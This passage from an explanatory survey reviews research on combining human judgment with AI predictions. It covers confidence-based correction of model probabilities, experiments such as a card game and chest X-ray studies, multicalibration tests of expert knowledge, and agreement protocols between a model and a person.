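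Predictions are hardest to correct at confidence levels the person rarely reports. If a doctor reports high confidence for only 5% of her patients, collecting 6,700 high-confidence cases takes about 134,000 patients. Collecting even 100 cases in each of that level's five bins takes about 10,000 patients.

### Outcomes remain the standard

The correction uses the person's confidence only to sort the cases, and sets the probabilities it displays from the outcomes. The model therefore does not learn to agree with her, although the term human-alignment may suggest that it does. In the four-cell example, the correction lowers the prediction from 60% to 45% when the doctor is confident that the outcome will occur, and raises it to 75% when she is doubtful. If a doctor were confident that a large set of patients were ill and only 10% of them turned out to be, the corrected predictions for that set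 would average 10%.

Her confidence matters only as far as it adds information about the outcome to the model's prediction. If it adds none and the model is calibrated, the outcome rate within each prediction bin is the same at every level of her confidence. The correction would then only round the predictions to bins if data were unlimited, and with limited data it would mainly add noise.

The corrected probability already takes the doctor's confidence into account, so she should not count it again. Suppose the doctor in the example thinks of low confidence as 30% and high confidence as 70%. If she averages her own probability with the displayed one, a displayed 45% becomes 57.5% when her confidence is high, and she acts when she shouldn't. Her other decisions don't change, so her accuracy falls back from 67.5% to 65%. An organisation that introduces the correction would have to explain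 this to its staff, some of whom may find it hard to set aside an opinion they have just been asked to state.

A doctor may also know things that her stated confidence does not express. The theory compares only rules that use her stated confidence and the model's. If she reports high confidence and then notices that the laboratory has mixed up two samples, she has a good reason to disregard the displayed probability.

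### Costs of relying on stated beliefs

The person has to state her confidence for every case, both when the analyst collects the calibration data and whenever someone uses the corrected model. This takes time, and two doctors with different opinions will see different probabilities for the same patient. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that letting the model's confidence depend on the person's departs from current practice, but argue that it can lead to better decisions.

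People's reports can also be inconsistent. A doctor might rate the same case low one day and high the next. If her reports are equally noisy before and after the correction, the displayed rates remain valid for the levels she reports, but those levels separate patients less well than consistent reports would. If the noise changes, the rates may be wrong.

Using a model may change what people believe. Li and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 participants to predict people's incomes, first alone, then with an AI system, and then alone again, with 40 tasks in each stage. The participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback on whether they were right reduced the effect.

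Asking for the person's opinion first prevents her from copying the prediction in the current case, but it doesn't undo the influence of earlier cases. If an analyst fits the correction to the opinions of doctors who have never used the model, "high" may mean something different after they have used it for a few months. The analyst can refit the correction on new data from doctors who already use the model, but this changes the predictions they see, which may shift their confidence again.

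People may also misreport their beliefs on purpose. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies people who have a stake in the decision their reports inform. In its example, a climate scientist with ties to construction companies might exaggerate the risk of extreme weather to encourage investment in flood barriers. The paper shows that the least manipulation possible under any payment scheme depends on how strongly the decision responds to the reports, the size of the competing interests, the budget for payments and the number of people reporting.

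If only the doctor uses the corrected probability, she has little reason to misreport her confidence, because she would mislead only herself. But suppose an insurer uses it to decide whether to approve treatment. In the four-cell example, when the original prediction is 60%, reporting low confidence gives a corrected probability of 75%, and reporting high confidence gives 45%. A doctor who knew this and wanted the treatment approved would have a reason to report low confidence even when she was confident. If she did, her later reports would no longer match those in the calibration set, and the displayed rates would be wrong.

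The correction can reflect an individual's beliefs only so closely, because every cell needs enough cases. With the four levels from the card game, the procedure treats reports of 30% and 45% alike. Ten levels with ten bins each would distinguish them but create 100 cells, so 2,000 cases would leave an average of 20 in each. Fitting a separate correction for each of 20 doctors would likewise turn the original 20 cells into 400.

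Pooling the doctors' data reduces the number of cases needed, but the displayed rates are correct only on average across the doctors. Suppose two doctors each contribute half the cases in a cell, and the outcome occurs in 70% of one doctor's cases and 40% of the other's. Both will see 55%. If the threshold for acting is 50%, both will act, although the second should not. An analyst could check each doctor's calibration within the pooled levels and fit separate corrections only for doctors whose errors are clearly larger than chance would explain.

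## Whether people decide better with predictions corrected this way

The case for correcting predictions by a person's confidence depends on users combining the model's probability with their own well. Real users may ignore the model, follow it too closely or count their own opinion twice. In the most direct test, a card game that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran with 703 participants, the correction brought players' guesses about 2 percentage points closer to the best possible ones. An earlier analysis of existing data had suggested that alignment matters but could not test the correction.

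### Four tasks with different alignment

In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photo showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw "AI" advice and could change both. The advice was really the average answer of about 50 other people, but the theory applies to any source of probabilities.

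The score in the table is the probability that a case with the outcome receives higher confidence than a case without it, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Task | Expected alignment error | Score of the AI alone | Assisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.00006 | 84.4% | Better than the AI |
| Painting | 0.00045 | 86.7% | Worse (82.0%) |
| Sarcasm | 0.0038 | 89.9% | Worse |
| Income | 0.0090 | 80.0% | Slightly worse (79.9%) |

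Advice improved people's scores on every task, but the city task was the only one where people with advice outscored the AI alone. It also had the best alignment, as the theory would lead us to expect. The other three tasks fit the theory less well. On the painting task, which had the second-best alignment, assisted people scored 4.7 points below the AI. On the income task, which had the worst, they scored only 0.1 points below it. A simpler explanation for these two results is that people move only part of the way towards good advice. Unassisted people scored 14 points below the AI on paintings but less than 3 points below it on incomes, so moving only part of the way would leave them further behind on paintings.

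The result for the city task may also depend on the choice of score. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports the plain accuracy of 246 people on the same four tasks. With advice that was right about 80% of the time, people were right 77.1% of the time on the city task and less often on the others.

The alignment errors are uncertain because each task had only about 32 different questions. A cell can contain more than a hundred answers, but all the answers to one question share the same outcome, and with eight bins for the AI's confidence, each bin covers about four questions. The size of the error also depends on how confidence is grouped. On the income task, the maximum alignment error was 0.298 with three levels of human confidence and eight bins for the AI's confidence, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues got 0.673 from the same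 data with four levels and ten bins.

The tasks also differ in which answer counted as the outcome. For sarcasm and income, it was always "yes, sarcastic" or "yes, above $50,000". For paintings and cities, the researchers chose one of the two answers at random. A general tendency to say "yes" can therefore cause misalignment in the first two tasks but should largely average out in the other two, which have the lowest errors.

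The data support one assumption of the theory. At every level of initial confidence, people raised their confidence more (or lowered it less) when the AI's confidence was higher, as someone using a monotone rule would. But nobody in this dataset saw corrected predictions, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

### A card game with adjustable alignment

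They ran that experiment and published it in 2025. In each of 24 rounds, the computer showed the player 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, then picked one card from the pile at random. The player stated a confidence from 0 to 100 that the picked card was red and guessed its colour. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both answers. Players gained a point for a correct final guess, lost a point for a wrong one, and received a bonus of £0.12 for each point they had at the end.

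The AI was calibrated by design. For each of its 12 confidence values, there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than that confidence implied and one with fewer by the same number. For example, a confidence of 54% corresponds to 35 red cards out of 65. One kind of pile might have 41 red cards and the other 29, which average 35.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied the alignment by changing which cards players saw. One group saw an unbiased sample. A second saw an exaggerated sample, with extra red cards from the redder pile and extra black cards from the other. A third saw a sample with the opposite bias. In the example, these players would typically see about 8 red cards among the 21 from the redder pile and about 15 from the mostly black pile, so they would be most confident of red when red was less likely.

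The fourth group also saw reversed samples, but their AI was corrected by binning within levels of the player's confidence. The data for the correction came from 302 other people who had played with reversed samples. The table includes only the players who remained after exclusions.

| Group | Players | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | AI's calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
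| Unbiased samples | 79 | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Exaggerated samples | 85 | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Reversed samples | 85 | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Reversed samples, corrected AI | 91 | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

The correction cut the maximum error by 40%. The paper's table shows the expected error falling to about a third of its original value, although the text describes the fall as "by a third". Ordinary calibration hardly changed, and it was better with reversed samples than in the two well-aligned groups. Any benefit of the correction is therefore unlikely to come from better overall calibration.

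### What the correction changed

Luck decides many rounds, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared each guess with the best guess, which is red if more than half of the pile is red. They looked separately at rounds where the player's first guess matched the best guess and rounds where it did not. The table shows how much more often the final guess matched.

| Comparison | First guess wrong | First guess right |
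|---|---|---|
| Unbiased or exaggerated samples, compared with reversed | At least 15 points more | 1 to 2 points less |
| Corrected AI, compared with uncorrected (both reversed) | 2 points more | 2 points more |

The corrected AI almost certainly led fewer players to abandon a good first guess, but the evidence that it helped players fix a wrong one is weak. The evidence ratio is the probability, given the data, that the corrected group really did better, divided by the probability that it did not. This ratio was above 100 for rounds where the first guess was right. For rounds where the first guess was wrong, it was 2.59, which corresponds to a probability of about 72% that the corrected group did better.

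A gain of 2 points is small in practice. Averaged over the AI's 12 confidence values, the more common colour wins about 46 percentage points more often than the other, so matching the best guess 2 points more often would add about one win per 100 rounds. It would add even less if the improvement came mostly from piles with nearly equal numbers of each colour.

The gap of at least 15 points suggests that alignment can matter much more than this. But the groups in that comparison also saw different cards, which affected how useful the AI was after a player's mistake. With exaggerated samples, whenever the cards pointed to the wrong colour, the AI's confidence was on the right side of 50%. With reversed samples, the player and the AI could easily both be wrong. In the earlier example, the pile with 29 red cards shows the player mostly red cards, and the AI's 54% also favours red. So the gap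 combines the effect of alignment with the effect of shared errors, which the original AI could not help players correct.

In principle, the correction can deal with shared errors. In the example, an ideal version would show about 45% to players who were confident of red and about 63% to those who were not. The version tested divided the AI's 12 values into five bins at each level of the player's confidence, so most bins mixed two or three values and blurred such differences. It recovered at most about an eighth of the gap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that finer bins or more calibration data would increase the effect, but they did not test this.

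The best monotone rule was barely less accurate with reversed samples than in the other groups, but the accuracy of the players' actual final guesses differed more noticeably. Misalignment therefore seems to have hurt mainly by making a good monotone rule harder to find.

### How far the result carries

A card game worked well as a first test because the researchers knew the right answer in every round, could set the alignment directly and did not need experts. But they had to bias the cards strongly to create the conflict. In the reversed samples, each red card was either four times or a quarter as likely to appear as each black card, depending on the pile. Nobody knows how often doctors' opinions conflict with a model's predictions in such a regular way. If such conflicts are rarer or weaker in a hospital, the correction would have less to fix.

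The players also had an inaccurate understanding of the AI. They were told that it saw every card but might make unknown errors, but its confidence was about as informative as a sample of 13 cards, and the players saw 21. A doctor who knew how a model performed might rely on it more or less than the players relied on the AI.

The correction also had better data than it would in practice, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez fitted it to the true shares of red cards. Fitting it to the colours of the picked cards instead, with about 310 rounds per cell, would have added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 2.8 percentage points. Errors of this size matter mainly for cells near 50%, where they can reverse the recommended guess.

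The exclusions are also a concern because the effect is so small. The researchers removed 61 of the 401 players in the four groups because their stated confidence was more than one standard deviation from the average in at least two of three test rounds. These players may be the hardest to help with a correction based on typical reports. The researchers removed 17 players from the group with reversed samples and only 9 from the corrected group. That difference could easily be chance, but a slightly different mix of players could also account for part of a 2-point gain.

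Finally, 24 rounds are too few to show whether the benefit lasts. Players might learn to rely on the corrected AI, which would increase the benefit. But their own confidence might drift towards the AI's, as in the income experiment by Li and colleagues. If so, a correction fitted to their earlier reports would become less accurate.

### Advice that people ignore

A corrected prediction helps only if people act on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy after seeing its answer was 49.8%. Each additional point of initial confidence lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Explanations of the AI's answer made participants more confident but no more accurate.

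A prediction corrected to account for a person's confidence can help most when that person is confident and wrong, but that is also when they are least likely to follow it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to overcome such resistance by exaggerating the advice. In their data, people changed their response only about half of the time. They trained a model to predict when people would change it and by how much, and used this model to choose a new way of displaying the advice. If z is the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed log-odds are

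αz + β when z is positive, and αz − β when z is negative

Here α stretches the advice and β pushes all of it away from 50%. With α = β = 1, advice of 55% appears as 77% and advice of 45% as 23%. The recommended answer never changes. The original advice was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074, so the transformation made its calibration worse by design.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, participants who saw the exaggerated advice nevertheless improved more than those who saw the original advice on nearly all of the four tasks. When the experiment was repeated with British participants, final accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

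These results are consistent with the theory of alignment. Alignment depends only on the order of the predictions, and exaggerating them doesn't change that order, so the alignment error stays the same. Exaggeration addresses the separate problem that people give good advice too little weight. An analyst could in principle correct the predictions first and then exaggerate them.

But exaggerating predictions would give up much of what calibration offers. Suppose a doctor should treat patients whose risk is at least 25%. With α = β = 1, a true risk of 30% is shown as 14%, so a doctor who takes the number at face value will wrongly withhold treatment. The experiment had only two answers and a natural threshold of 50%, so exaggeration could not change which answer the advice favored.

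The advice was also more accurate than the participants, so following it more often helped them. It was right about 90% of the time on paintings and 78% on incomes, and the gains were larger where it was more accurate. Participants in the original data collection were told that the advice was about 80% accurate. If those in the new experiment were told the same, the exaggeration may have partly made up for this understatement of the advice's accuracy on paintings. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time.

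### Learning what the numbers mean

People adapt, at least when they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge in each of 50 trials whether an AI's answer was correct. The question was supposedly which colour had more dots in a short animation, but the numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each trial, participants learned whether their judgement was correct. The table shows their accuracy in the first and last ten trials.

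| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

An AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident did no lasting harm, because participants learned to adjust for it. This suggests that the benefit of exaggerated advice might also fade once people see how often it is wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on individual questions.

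Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. This fits the theory's focus on the order of predictions. A misaligned model may be even harder to learn, because the order can be wrong at one level of the person's confidence and right at another. But participants had no useful knowledge to combine with the AI's, so the experiment did not test alignment directly.

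Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2026) examine how alignment affects learning when both parties have information. Perfect alignment leaves only one threshold to learn for each level of human confidence. They prove that when there are few levels compared with the number of decisions T, the total loss from learning can be kept to about √(T × log T), a bound that does not depend on the number of levels.

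To test this on imperfect data, they replayed the card game and the four earlier tasks in 100 random orders. One algorithm learned the best decision for each cell separately, and three others assumed that the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises. Those three had smaller losses than the first while learning the best rule in every card-game group and on every task except income, where the assumption was badly wrong.

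In the card game with reversed samples, the three algorithms succeeded despite the misalignment. They only need the outcome to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises at each fixed level of human confidence. That was roughly true in the game, where the conflict was between different levels of human confidence. In the example with the AI at 54%, a learner has to discover that it should require higher AI confidence before guessing red when the visible cards are mostly red. An algorithm can learn this easily, but a person may find it hard to accept.

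The experiments show that the structure of the data makes learning easier for an algorithm. No human learners took part, so the experiments did not test whether people learn faster from a better-aligned model.

### Evidence from professionals

A brief search of preprints and the medical research database PubMed found no replication of the card game and no test of the correction with doctors or other professionals. Studies of doctors using AI usually address different questions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images without AI and again with it three months later. They saw the AI's diagnoses but no probabilities, so the study did not test how they would use corrected probabilities.

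*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* comes closer to addressing this question. Trainee radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and then reconsidered with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings but their rating in only 9.7%, and confidence rose much more often than it fell. The AI seems mostly to have reassured them, which is useful only if the original rating was right. Because no comparison group read the images a second time without AI, some of the change may come from looking twice.

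A proper test would record each doctor's probability first, then show either the original or the corrected prediction at random and compare the decisions with the eventual outcomes. If doctors were right 80% of the time and the correction added 2 percentage points, as in the card game, the study would need about 6,400 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the ear study collected 1,300 readings with AI. The test would actually need more than 6,400 decisions per group because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. It would also need separate cases to calibrate the correction before the study began.

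## Finding the cases where an expert knows more than the model

The correction for human confidence needs a person's opinion on every case. Experts have limited time, so a hospital may want to ask for their opinion only where it would improve the forecast. The common approach of asking when the model's confidence is low does not always work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on some datasets a model's confidence was about the same whether its answers were right or wrong, so confidence could not be used to find the cases where the model needed help.

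In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use multicalibration to divide the cases into subsets where no model from a chosen class can distinguish cases with different outcomes. They then check whether an expert can.

### Subsets that no model can separate

The class might contain all small decision trees, or a short list of existing models. A subset of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

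|Cov(f(x), y)| ≤ α

where Cov is the covariance within the subset, meaning the average of f(x) × y minus the product of the two averages. It is zero if the outcome is equally common at every prediction, and it can never exceed 0.25 for quantities between 0 and 1. A multicalibrated partition divides all the cases into such subsets. Knowing a patient's subset may reveal a lot about her risk, but the models can add almost nothing to it.

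The name comes from the weighted definition of multicalibration, with models in place of groups. If a predictor is multicalibrated in this sense, then among cases that share a prediction, its errors are nearly uncorrelated with the output of every model in the class. Those cases therefore form an indistinguishable subset.

Boosting can build such a predictor. In outline:

1. Sort the cases by their current prediction.
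2. At each level, find the model in the class with the lowest squared error.
3. If it lowers the squared error there by at least α², use its predictions for that level and sort the cases again.
4. Stop when no level can improve by that much.

Each level is then 2α-indistinguishable because, as in the earlier correction procedures, a larger covariance would allow another correction that lowers the squared error by at least α². The proof assumes that the class also contains rescaled and shifted versions of its models.

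The guarantee is hard to achieve in practice. To keep every covariance below 0.01, the procedure has to detect improvements in squared error as small as 0.000025, which would take roughly 100,000 cases or more at each level.

When there are only a few models, the analyst can find indistinguishable subsets without boosting, by grouping cases so that each model's predictions are nearly constant within a subset. If no model's predictions vary by more than 4α within a subset, the subset is α-indistinguishable.

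### Testing the expert within a subset

Suppose the models cannot separate a subset of 100 patients, 40 of whom are ill. A doctor then predicts who is ill.

| Doctor's prediction | Ill | Not ill | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Not ill | 10 | 40 | 20% |

If we code her predictions as 1 and 0, their covariance with the outcome is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10. Forecasting 40% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.24. Forecasting 60% when she predicts 1 and 20% when she predicts 0 lowers it to 0.20.

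The method does this by fitting a separate regression in each subset:

forecast = γ + β × (expert's prediction)

In the example, γ is 20% and β is 40 percentage points. If the expert's predictions do not vary with the outcome, β is zero and the forecast does not depend on them.

Alur and colleagues prove that in every subset, and for every model f in the class,

squared error of the regression + 4 × Cov(y, expert)² ≤ squared error of f + 2α

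In the example, the second term is 0.04. With α = 0.01, the regression's squared error is therefore at least 0.02 lower than that of any model in the class.

The proof compares the model and the regression on the expert's forecast with a baseline that predicts the subset's average outcome for everyone. The baseline's squared error is Var(y). A model's squared error is at least Var(y) − 2Cov(f, y), and Cov(f, y) is at most α on the subset, so no model's error can be more than 2α lower than the baseline's. The regression reduces the baseline's error by Cov(y, expert)² ÷ Var(expert). Because the expert's forecast lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most one quarter, so this reduction is at least 4Cov(y, expert)².

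The theorem thus guarantees an improvement whenever the absolute value of the expert's covariance exceeds √(α/2), which is about 0.071 for α = 0.01. When the models give only yes-or-no answers, a covariance this large in a subset also means that no model in the class captures everything the expert's prediction reveals about the outcome there.

These results assume that the partition is multicalibrated and that the analyst knows the exact regression coefficients. Estimating them from a sample adds error. The expert can also contribute free text, such as clinical notes, if an algorithm turns the text into a forecast that scaling or shifting would not improve much.

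### Chest X-rays

The main experiment used eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The models were trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients and tested on 500 other X-rays. Eight radiologists had read the test X-rays. The majority view of five served as the correct answer, and the other three were tested as experts. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, the radiologists were about as accurate overall as the models.

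All eight models predicted atelectasis in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%). Their answers did not vary within this subset, so it is perfectly indistinguishable for these models, with α = 0. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The last column of the table, calculated from these counts, gives the squared error after a regression on each radiologist's answers or, for the models, after forecasting the average rate for everyone.

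| | Right among the 106 | Right among the 42 | Covariance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 0.055 | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 0.041 | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 0.025 | 0.196 |

Each radiologist recognised some of the models' false alarms but also missed some real cases. The models gave 106 correct answers and the three radiologists gave 107, 97 and 107, so replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would have produced at most one more correct answer. So although a radiologist's opinion added information for nearly 30% of patients, far fewer would have received a better diagnosis.

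The opinions are more useful for adjusting probabilities. Atelectasis was present in 79% of the patients when the first radiologist saw it and in 49% when she did not. Using these rates as forecasts lowers the squared error in the subset by about 8%. Even that figure is slightly optimistic, because the regression is fitted and tested on the same patients.

Alur and colleagues report similar results for pleural effusion and consolidation, where at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. The results for an enlarged heart and for edema looked similar, but there was too little data to be sure.

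The experiment may overstate how much information the radiologists had that the models lacked. It used only the models' yes-or-no answers, but image classifiers usually also produce a score. If the 42 false alarms tended to have lower scores, the scores alone could have identified some of them. The correct answers also came from radiologists reading the same images, so the radiologists being tested may have matched those answers partly because of shared training. On the other hand, the radiologists being tested saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who had also examined the patient might have added more.

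In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of shared training by using blood tests as the outcome. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and compared them with radiologists' written reports. For every model, the best forecast from the model and the reports together was better than the best from either alone. But they analyzed each model separately, so this doesn't show that the reports would add anything to a better model.

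### A larger class of models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also tested a class with infinitely many models. People looked at photos of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The models were decision trees up to five levels deep that used 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The boosted predictor was right on 72.2% of new photos, compared with 67.3% for the best of four groups of people. But within each of the predictor's three subsets, all four groups' guesses still varied with the outcome.

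However, the predictor had probably overfitted. All its predictions were at most 10% or at least 90%, but it was wrong on more than a quarter of the photos. Other trees might therefore have found further patterns within the subsets. People also saw the whole photo, so a model given the whole photo might match what they added.

### Emergency patients

The method grew out of a simpler test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome, such as an urgent procedure, death or readmission. As predictions of these outcomes, the physicians' decisions were right 55% of the time. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics. Admitting only patients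 with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of those with adverse outcomes, while the physicians missed about 1%.

To check whether the physicians knew something beyond the nine characteristics, the researchers paired patients who matched on all nine and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping made the decisions less accurate in 42 and more accurate in only 2. If the physicians had no extra information, the two numbers should be about equal. So no model that uses only those nine characteristics can capture everything the physicians knew.

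This test shows that physicians add information, but not for which patients. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups whose members had identical characteristics, averaging about four patients each. They then used boosting with trees up to three levels deep to reduce the number of groups to seven. The physicians' decisions were still informative within these groups.

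Adding the physicians' decisions improved accuracy slightly on the remaining 724 patients, lowering the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362. The improvement was not significant, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, though directly comparing the two forecasts for each patient might have been more sensitive.

The subsets also help a hospital choose which decisions to automate. In each of the seven subsets, it could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The table compares two of these policies with the physicians.

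| Policy | Decisions automated | Admitted, adverse outcome | Admitted, no adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the highest-risk subset automatically | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Ask physicians in only one subset | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Per 1,000 patients, the last policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more people who go on to have an adverse outcome. Clinical guidelines expect automated rules to catch at least 99% of such patients, so this policy would not be acceptable. The researchers also compared the policies on the same 724 patients they used to report these results, which makes the selected policies look somewhat better than they are.

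Admission itself might also explain part of the link between decisions and outcomes, because only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure in the hospital. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because they counted readmissions among patients sent home and a different specialist usually decides on the procedure.

### When people choose whether to follow the model

In many hospitals, the physician decides when to use the algorithm. One might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. Alur, Raghavan and Shah show that a single predictor can serve both physicians if the partition of patients also accounts for these habits. Predicting the average outcome in each subset is then nearly as accurate as any model in the class on the cases where the physician follows the prediction. The squared error on those cases can exceed the model's by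 at most 6α divided by the share of the subset for which the physician follows the prediction. With α = 0.01 and a share of one half, this is 0.12, which is large for a squared error. The physicians' habits also have to be simple enough to describe using the recorded data.

When people combine a model's predictions with their own judgment, they can lose much of the available information. In an analysis of deepfake detection, Guo and colleagues estimated that a model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about whether a video was fake. People's own judgments contained about 15%, and their judgments after seeing the model's predictions contained only about 30%. A regression fitted to the model's predictions and people's own judgments would at least keep the information in the model's predictions.

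*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the swap test to experts who take actions, in this case university advisers who had access to an algorithm's risk alerts. The advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and chose from 20 kinds of help. For five kinds, which made up about two thirds of the help given, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results even after accounting for the data an algorithm could use. This link does not prove that the advisers chose well, because help that benefits every student equally would create it even if advisers gave it out at random.

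### When the expert's advantage disappears

A positive test shows only that the expert knows something the chosen class of models cannot extract from their inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, for example, leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. If physicians did better mainly because they asked about these drugs, giving the model that information could remove their advantage. The eight X-ray models date from 2021 or earlier, so newer ones might detect what the radiologists saw. A hospital should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes its model.

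Some organisations deliberately leave information out of a model for the expert to use. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection agency whose algorithm used only past records, with no explicit information about current concerns. The study suggests that this may have helped workers complement the algorithm. But withholding useful data can make a model less accurate, so the benefit depends on how well people use what they know.

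Even a better model cannot use information it never receives, such as what a doctor learns from talking to a patient. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system that assigns each case to a person or a model must identify where each is better, which becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. A multicalibrated partition can identify subsets of patients for whom the doctor helps on average, but not the individual patients about whom she knows more.

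Smaller subsets would narrow the search, but they make the test noisier. If an expert has no information, chance alone gives the estimated covariance a standard deviation of up to 0.25 ÷ √n in a subset of n cases. With 100 cases this is 0.025, as large as the third radiologist's covariance in the X-ray study. Testing many subsets adds false positives, since about 33 of 669 groups would pass at the 5% level by chance. Richer classes of models usually produce more subsets, so comparing an expert with stronger models requires more cases with both the expert's opinion and a known outcome.

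## Exchanging predictions until two parties agree

The methods so far combine a person's opinion with a model's prediction once. In a conversation, each party can revise its prediction after hearing the other's. Economists and computer scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, first between ideal reasoners and more recently between parties that only have to be calibrated.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

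Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who started with the same probabilities (a common prior) and then saw different evidence. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

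To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice puts the chance of rain at 70%. She would then say 70% in every situation that fits the common knowledge. An outsider with the same prior who knew only the common knowledge would average over those situations and also say 70%. If it were also common knowledge that Bob says 40%, the same reasoning would make the outsider say 40%, which contradicts the 70%.

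Two people usually need to exchange probabilities more than once to agree, because each announcement is new evidence. When Bob hears Alice's 70%, he revises his 40%, and Alice then has to respond to his new figure. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson showed that two ideal reasoners who take turns announcing their current probabilities need at most 1/(ε²δ) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit does not depend on how much either of them knows.

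In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because she had already taken his 5% into account when she replied. An ordinary person in Bob's place might move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness. Ideal reasoners also need a probability for every possible state of the world, and there are far too many states for a person or a computer to handle.

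### Replacing ideal reasoning with calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* that the parties don't need to be ideal reasoners or share a prior to reach agreement. In their protocol, a model and a person discuss one case per day.

1. The model announces a probability based on its own information.
2. The person replies with a probability based on her information and what she has heard.
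3. They continue in turn until an announcement is within ε of the one before it.
4. Both learn the outcome and move on to the next day's case.

Let pₖ be the prediction announced in round k. A party is conversation calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and all values v and v′,

E[y | pₖ = v, pₖ₋₁ = v′] = v

where the average covers the days on which the conversation reaches round k. This is multicalibration with the other party's last announcement defining the groups. The earlier correction for human confidence imposes the same condition on the model alone, for a single round.

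Exact values rarely recur, so the working definition sorts the other party's announcements into bins and allows some error. It also leaves out everything said before the last announcement, which limits the data required. With ten bins for each party's prediction, there are 100 cells per round. If the condition covered the whole conversation, each additional round would multiply that number by ten.

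### A short exchange

In the four-block example, suppose the model's only input is whether a patient belongs to A, and a doctor knows only whether the patient belongs to B. They exchange predictions until two successive ones are within 5 points of each other.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, model | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
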